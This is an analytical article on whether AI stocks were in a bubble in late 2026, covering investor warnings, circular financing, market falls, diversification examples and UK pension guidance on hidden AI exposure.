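Howard Marks, co-chairman of the investment firm Oaktree Capital, told Bloomberg for its report of 18 October that he did not think AI shares were in a bubble. He had warned about internet shares shortly before they collapsed in 2000.

Marks thinks a bubble requires a state of mind as well as high prices. In a bubble, investors become reckless and lose sight of the risk, while anyone who has stayed out feels foolish. In October 2026 he saw the fear of missing out, but people who kept comparing AI with the dot-com years were clearly aware of the danger. He argued that if enough investors are suspicious, any bubble is probably a restrained one.

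Bloomberg found some support for this. Inflation, the war with Iran and uncertainty about the November elections had kept investors far from euphoric for much of the year. Past crashes had also come up on company calls with investors, although Bloomberg counted just 15 such calls in the second-quarter reporting season, when hundreds of large companies hold one.

Marks's reply is weak because people can discuss a risk without acting on it. Nearly half of the managers in Bank of America's survey expected an AI bubble the following year, yet managers as a group held more technology than at any time in six years. Hock Tan, chief executive of Broadcom and a beneficiary of the boom, said it had attracted investors who didn't know what they were buying and behaved as if they were in a casino.

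The dot-com bubble also had well-known critics, including Marks and Shiller, who published his book *Irrational Exuberance* in March 2000, the month the market peaked. Their warnings did not keep the bubble small. Marks may be right that doubts were more widespread in 2026, but that is a difference of degree and is hard to measure.

### Who worried about circular financing

Brookes's warning appears unusual for October because its headline was about circular financing. Most of the other warnings in the table are known only from short news reports, so a speaker may have raised the subject without a reporter mentioning it.

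| Person | When | Main grounds in the reports | Circular or vendor financing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookes | 1 October | Valuations and AI-driven concentration | Yes, in the headline |
| Sipahimalani | 7 October | Returns to users, regulation, safety, inflation | Not mentioned |
| Dalio | 7 October | Debt, interest rates, concentration, the need for cash | Not mentioned |
| Novogratz | Week of 5 October | Growing speculation | Not mentioned |
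| Klement | By 8 October | Hyperscalers' lack of free cash flow and the cost of debt | Not mentioned |
| O'Rourke | 18 October | Debt and subsidised chip purchases | Yes |
| Marks | 18 October | Investors' state of mind | Yes, in an earlier memo |

Brookes's view is closest to that of O'Rourke, the JonesTrading strategist, who told Bloomberg that the industry had taken vendor financing to a new level. O'Rourke treated vendor financing as one part of a wider debt problem.

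Marks raised circular financing ten months before Brookes. In a memo of 9 December 2025, he listed it among his concerns and cited the telecom companies of the late 1990s as a precedent, EconoTimes reports, but he concluded that the evidence did not establish a bubble. In February 2026 he wrote that investors still had to work out how much AI revenue ultimately came from end users. He has estimated that it may take about ten years to learn whether the data centres earn enough to justify their cost.

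The others may have preferred to talk about interest rates because rates can explain why trouble would start at a particular time, and Dalio and Klement were both trying to estimate that time. Circular financing makes a downturn worse but doesn't help predict when one will begin, because it can continue for years while the supplier has cash and confidence.

Narrow leadership, with a few companies holding up the index, is no better a guide to timing.

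CoreWeave is relevant to the different arguments because it relies on both borrowed money and Nvidia's backing. Its bonds fell in October despite that backing, so lenders had evidently noticed the risk. This counts against the idea that lenders were being misled about the risk because of supplier money. The fall also shows that a supplier's support doesn't fully protect a weak customer when interest rates rise.

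### From late October to early December

Technology shares fell further in the second half of October, but the rest of the market held up. The Nasdaq 100 fell about 7%, from 31,161 when 24/7 Wall St.'s *Ray Dalio warns the AI bubble is close to bursting* (2026) appeared on 7 October to 29,020 when the site published *An investment firm warns the S&P 500 faces a 30% drop* (2026) on 24 October. Over the same period, the S&P 500 lost about 2%, while the Dow Jones Industrial Average, made up of 30 large companies from many industries, gained about 2%. Investors seem to have been moving out of technology more than out of shares as a whole.

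On 27 October, Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, said that most S&P 500 companies had yet to see clear gains from AI, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Has Delivered 'Zero Payoff' Outside Big Tech* (2026). Sipahimalani had expected this risk to arise in 2027. Apollo is one of the six firms that plan to raise $500 billion for Nvidia's customers, so Slok had no obvious commercial reason to be pessimistic. The International Monetary Fund warned at about the same time that falling valuations could spread losses across world markets.

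In November, fund managers cut their net overweight in technology from 37% to 12%, the largest monthly cut since June 2006. An AI bubble became their biggest worry again, followed by whether cloud companies could service their growing debts. About 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital expenditure within six months. In September, only 14% had expected one by the end of the year, a shorter period.

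Only 3% of them forecast a recession, and they held even less cash than in October, so they were not preparing for a general slump. Bank of America's strategists thought that the euphoria had ended but that investors weren't yet frightened enough for shares to be a bargain.

On 18 November, Sanders (2026), in *Mid Wynd's Boyle*, quoted a fund manager who thought the "euphoric AI bubble" might already have burst. Nvidia's strong results brought some relief the same day, but by 20 November its shares were still about 40% lower than a month earlier. The Nasdaq lost $4 trillion in one week of November, equal to 16% of the Magnificent Seven's value on 6 October.

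Losses on that scale are harder to dismiss as ordinary volatility than October's 5.5% loss. They coincided with a change in how much professional investors expected companies to spend, and Klement had said such a change would bring the shares down. But Nvidia's fall also followed reports of an investigation into its accounting, so it can't be attributed to weaker confidence in AI alone.

At the end of November Steve Eisman, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, still thought the larger fall lay ahead. He warned that AI spending could drop by 30% and that AI might account for 60% of the S&P 500 (Puri, 2026, *Steve Eisman Warns AI Spending Could Fall 30%*). That 60% is nearly twice the weight usually given for the Magnificent Seven, so he must have been counting many other companies whose profits depend on the same spending. If he is right, an investor who sold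 all seven would still have a good deal of money invested in companies that depend on AI spending.

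## Diversification as the response

Professional Adviser's summary of the Warrington talk mentions the importance of diversification but does not list what Brookes suggested holding. His answers to investors in April are the fullest guide to what he might have meant, although markets had changed by October.

Spreading money across many holdings helps only if they don't all fall for the same reason. By autumn 2026, some of the obvious alternatives to American technology shares depended on the same data-centre spending.

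### Brookes's preferences in April 2026

In April, after about two years of caution, Brookes was raising Quilter's American holdings toward a neutral position. According to Boring Money, he also thought markets would benefit from an incoming Federal Reserve governor who seemed inclined to cut interest rates. The Fed raised rates in September, so one of his reasons for optimism had weakened by the time he spoke to the advisers.

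If Quilter had finished closing the gap by October, its portfolios held about as much in American shares as their benchmarks while Brookes was warning about concentration. That would be reasonable for a manager who wants a mix of assets and doesn't claim to know when prices will fall, but odd for one who expected a crash soon.

The earlier caution may have cost Quilter's customers little. Over 2024 and 2025, the MSCI World index of developed markets, which is mostly American, rose about 40% in dollars before dividends, and the MSCI Emerging Markets index rose about 37%. Customers' results depended on where Quilter put the money and when, because emerging markets lagged by 12 percentage points in 2024 and made up most of the difference in 2025.

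Among other regions, Brookes was most positive about Japan, citing its new growth-focused government. He also liked the medium-term prospects of China and India. He warned that the families controlling several large Indian conglomerates might have different priorities from their shareholders, and told investors to check that they would share in the gains. Partly for that reason, he preferred active emerging-market funds, whose managers choose individual companies, to index funds. He used an Allspring fund for emerging markets and liked JP Morgan's India fund.

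He was less sure of bonds. He said that between 2022 and 2025 falling inflation raised bond prices while economic growth raised share prices, so the two moved together. He expected inflation to rise, which tends to hurt bonds. For protection, he was looking at hedge-fund strategies, including long-short equity funds from Janus Henderson and JPMorgan.

A long-short fund buys shares its manager favours and bets against others. Suppose it puts £100 on each side and the market falls. If the shares it bought lose 15% and the shares it bet against lose 25%, it makes £10. If the manager picks badly, the fund loses money whichever way the market goes.

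### AI in a global index fund

A global index fund can be less diversified than its number of holdings suggests. Trackinsight's *iShares MSCI ACWI ETF* (2026) describes a fund that had 2,189 holdings across developed and emerging markets on 31 August, but puts its "effective diversification" at 111. That figure appears to be the number of equal-sized holdings that would spread the money as widely.

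Of every £100 in the fund, £4.87 was in Nvidia, £3.43 in Microsoft, £3.41 in Alphabet, £2.41 in Amazon and £1.20 in Meta. Another £4.44 was in three chipmakers: Broadcom, the American memory manufacturer Micron, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors. Nearly £20 was therefore in eight companies that make AI chips or buy them in bulk. A further £4.46 was in Apple, whose profits depend much less on data centres.

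Counting smaller companies raises the figure. MSCI (2026) valued the technology shares in the same index at $31.5 trillion at the end of October. TSMC's value and its weight in the fund imply that the whole index was worth about $104 trillion in August, so technology made up roughly 30% of it. MSCI puts Alphabet, Amazon and Meta in other sectors, and adding them brings the total to about 37%. That total overstates AI exposure because it includes Apple and software companies that AI might harm. A reasonable range for AI exposure is a fifth to a third of the index.

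### Chipmakers in emerging markets and Japan

An investor who switched from a global index fund to an emerging-markets fund to reduce their exposure to AI would probably have increased it. MSCI reported that, at the end of August, TSMC made up 15.1% of the MSCI Emerging Markets index, Samsung 7.2% and SK Hynix 5.5%. Technology companies together made up 41.6%.

Much of that change was recent. In April, the month of Brookes's webinar, technology's share of the index rose from 31.8% to nearly 37%, and Taiwan overtook China as the largest country in it, according to MSCI's *Taiwan at the top* (2026). Neuberger Berman (2026), an American fund manager, attributed 14 percentage points of a 22% rise in the index during 2026 to TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, and called the rise a "ghost rally".

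Emerging-market shares still looked cheap in August, at about 10 times expected earnings against 18.6 times for developed markets. But they traded at 15.2 times the previous year's earnings, so analysts must have expected profits to grow by about half within a year. For the chipmakers, that growth depends on orders that circular financing helps to pay for. If those orders fall short, emerging-markets funds will have been more expensive than the earnings forecasts implied.

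South Korea is the extreme case. JRJ reported that Samsung and SK Hynix made up 55% of its main index in July, when the index had already fallen 20% from its June high. Such shares face other dangers besides weaker demand for AI. Sanders (2026) reported in *Memories of tech bubble rise as AI stocks sell off* that, later in July, the launch of a new Chinese memory-chip stock shook confidence in Samsung and its rivals.

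Brookes's preference for active funds helps here, although Boring Money reports that his reason is corporate governance, not chips. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix made up almost a third of one widely used Asian index, more than many active funds' rules allow them to hold, according to Zawya's *How a few AI chip giants warped Asia's stock picking game*. A fund with such limits will lag the index when the three companies soar and should lose less than the index when they fall. Funds that invest only in India or China avoid all three.

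Japan's stock market was much less dependent on AI. At the end of September, the largest clearly AI-related companies in MSCI's Japan index were Tokyo Electron and Advantest, which make equipment for producing and testing chips, and SoftBank, an investor in OpenAI. Together they made up 9% of the index, according to MSCI's figures.

The fall in technology shares that autumn partly tested this approach. Tokyo Electron lost 27% of its dollar value in October and November and Advantest lost 19%, but Toyota gained 15% and Sony 17%. The whole index lost 8% between the September factsheet and MSCI's November one. Japanese shares therefore offered some but not complete protection, since the country's largest bank, Mitsubishi UFJ, also lost 14%.

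### Regions, cheap shares and bonds from 2000 to 2002

Investing in other regions gave investors little protection in the dot-com crash. The S&P 500 lost about 38% over the calendar years 2000 to 2002, including dividends. Emerging markets lost about as much in dollar terms, most of it in 2000, and Japanese shares lost more than half their value.

Avoiding expensive shares worked far better. The Russell 1000 Value index, which holds large American companies with low prices relative to their assets, lost about 15%, while its counterpart for fast-growing companies lost more than half. American investment-grade bonds gained about a third.

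Bonds did so well partly because the Fed cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.25% during those years, which raised the value of bonds already paying higher rates. Rates and inflation were rising in autumn 2026, so Brookes's doubts about bonds were reasonable.

High yields gave bondholders some protection. A new ten-year bond yielding 5.3% would lose about 5% of its price, roughly one year's interest, if yields immediately rose to 6%. If a crash led the Fed to cut rates and yields fell to 4%, the bond would gain more than 10%. Bonds would therefore protect a portfolio better if AI shares fell because customers weren't paying than if they fell because inflation was pushing up interest rates.

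### If AI shares halved

Suppose one investor has £10,000 in a global index fund and another spreads £10,000 across the holdings in the table. AI-related shares then lose 50%, all other shares lose 10%, and bonds and long-short funds keep their value. The second portfolio is invented for illustration and is not Quilter's. The example ignores currencies, fees and dividends.

AI-related shares make up 30% of the global fund. Losses on those shares reduce the fund's value by 15%, and losses on everything else reduce it by another 7% of its original value, so the first investor loses £2,200.

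| Second investor's holding | Amount | Assumed AI share | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global index fund | £4,000 | 30% | £880 |
| Cheaper shares | £1,500 | None | £150 |
| Japanese index fund | £1,000 | 10% | £140 |
| Emerging-markets index fund | £1,000 | 40% | £260 |
| Government bonds | £2,000 | None | None |
| Long-short funds | £500 | None | None |
| Total | £10,000 | 17% | £1,430 |

The second investor loses £770 less. Of that, £550 comes from the bonds and long-short funds, and £180 from the cheaper shares. Holding Japanese shares reduces the loss by £80, but holding emerging-market shares adds £40 to it. Most of the benefit in this example comes from owning fewer shares, and very little from owning shares in more countries.

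The result depends on the assumptions. If the bonds and long-short funds also lost 10%, the second investor's loss would rise to £1,680. In a general slump, with other shares losing 30%, the first investor would lose £3,600 and the second £2,590. The second investor still loses less in both cases, but the loss in a slump would alarm anyone who had thought the portfolio safe.

If AI-related shares instead rose 50% and other shares rose 10%, the second investor would make £770 less than the first.

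### Panmure Liberum's defensive shares

In November, Klement's firm, Panmure Liberum, went further than diversification and announced a "fully defensive position" after the S&P 500 fell below its 200-day average, the signal Klement had named in October. *UK stocks are "best hiding place" as AI bubble nears burst* (Young, 2026) lists the ten British-listed shares that Klement and his colleague Francisca Reis recommended, starting with the drug companies GSK and AstraZeneca and the consumer-goods company Unilever.

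The analysts joked that the best positions were "cash and the foetal positions", but most of their readers manage share funds and can't move into cash. Their list therefore helps readers choose which shares to own, while a private saver first has to decide whether to own so many. In the example above, a portfolio of only shares unrelated to AI would lose £1,000, less than the diversified one. But ten companies carry risks of their own. If one of ten equal holdings halves in value, the portfolio loses 5% whatever happens to AI.

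Three of the ten are Experian, Sage and Relx, technology companies whose shares had fallen because investors feared AI would take their customers. Klement and Reis thought the shares might rally when the bubble burst. That fits Brookes's April view of companies that own valuable data.

The three shares are a good hedge against AI tools proving less useful than people expect, but a poorer one against a financing crisis. If CoreWeave and OpenAI ran out of money while the tools kept improving, AI shares could crash and software companies could keep losing customers.

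A 200-day average also gives false alarms. An investor who sells when an index falls below its average at 95 and buys back when it rises back above the average at 100 loses about 5%, and this can happen several times in a volatile year. But in a long decline like that of 2000 to 2002, the same rule would have avoided much of the loss.

### The Pensions Regulator on hidden exposure

Britain's Pensions Regulator published guidance on AI concentration on 22 October, three weeks after Brookes's talk. It warned that workplace pension schemes may have "hidden exposure", as reported in Professional Pensions' *TPR publishes guidance to help guard against 'hidden' AI portfolio exposure* (2026).

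The regulator wants trustees to add up direct and indirect AI exposure across everything a scheme owns, instead of judging each fund separately. They should test the portfolio against severe but plausible market falls, and question their advisers and managers. They should also check whether diversification would still work if correlations between investments changed in a downturn. Actuarial Post's *TPR guidance on “hidden” AI risks in pension portfolios* adds that trustees should take "proportionate action" suited to their scheme, though the regulator does not tell them to sell.

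Circular financing makes this kind of exposure harder to see. Suppose a pension scheme owns Nvidia shares through an index fund, part of a data centre through an infrastructure fund, and loans to a neocloud through a private-credit fund. Its reports show three types of asset run by three managers. If OpenAI stopped paying its bills, the data centre could lose its tenant, the neocloud could lose its customer, and Nvidia could lose a customer and the value of the protections attached to a guarantee, in the same month.

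*TPR’s AI Concentration Risk Guidance & its Impact on Investment risk* (Tapper, 2026) advertised a December talk by Adam Gillespie of the pension consultancy XPS. The talk would start with circular AI investment and then cover credit, infrastructure and private markets.

The regulator's approach is more demanding than general advice to diversify, because it requires trustees to find out what they own. Private savers would struggle to follow it, because although they can look up the largest holdings in an index fund, few could find out which of their funds had lent to CoreWeave.

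### Staying invested and the cost of leaving early

Several investment managers recommended staying in the market with a broader mix of investments. Frick (*Staying invested when the old rules break*, 2026) argued in July that markets reward investors who adapt rather than those who claim to predict the future. After the November fall, Burdett (*Warning lights flash for yesterday's winners*, 2026) pointed out that popular investments are not necessarily diversified. Warne (*What the contradictions in the market tell us*, 2026) called a balanced portfolio more important than ever. Burdett runs multi-manager funds, so he, like Brookes, has a commercial interest in recommending diversification.

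Cowan made the argument more fully in his 2025 post for Quilter. He wrote that even the greatest investors are right only a little more than half the time, so a portfolio should have several ways to succeed. He suspected that many people were buying American technology shares reluctantly, because they couldn't bear to keep missing the gains, and that they might quickly sell. But he thought a reversal would be very hard to time.

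MSCI's returns show how much investors can lose by selling too early. The table shows how far developed-market shares would have to fall after August 2026 for investors who sold one, three or five years earlier and held cash to have done as well as those who kept their shares. It leaves out dividends and assumes that cash earned 4% a year, which is generous for 2021 and 2022.

| Sold at the end of | Rise in MSCI World by August 2026 | Fall needed to match cash |
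|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 19% | 13% |
| August 2023 | 66% | 32% |
| August 2021 | 58% | 23% |

Dividends of 1.5% a year would raise the middle figure to about 35%. If the S&P 500 fell 36%, as Klement forecast in October, and other markets fell as far, investors who sold in August 2023 would therefore end up about level with those who stayed invested. To come out ahead, they would also have to buy back near the bottom, when the news would probably be at its worst.
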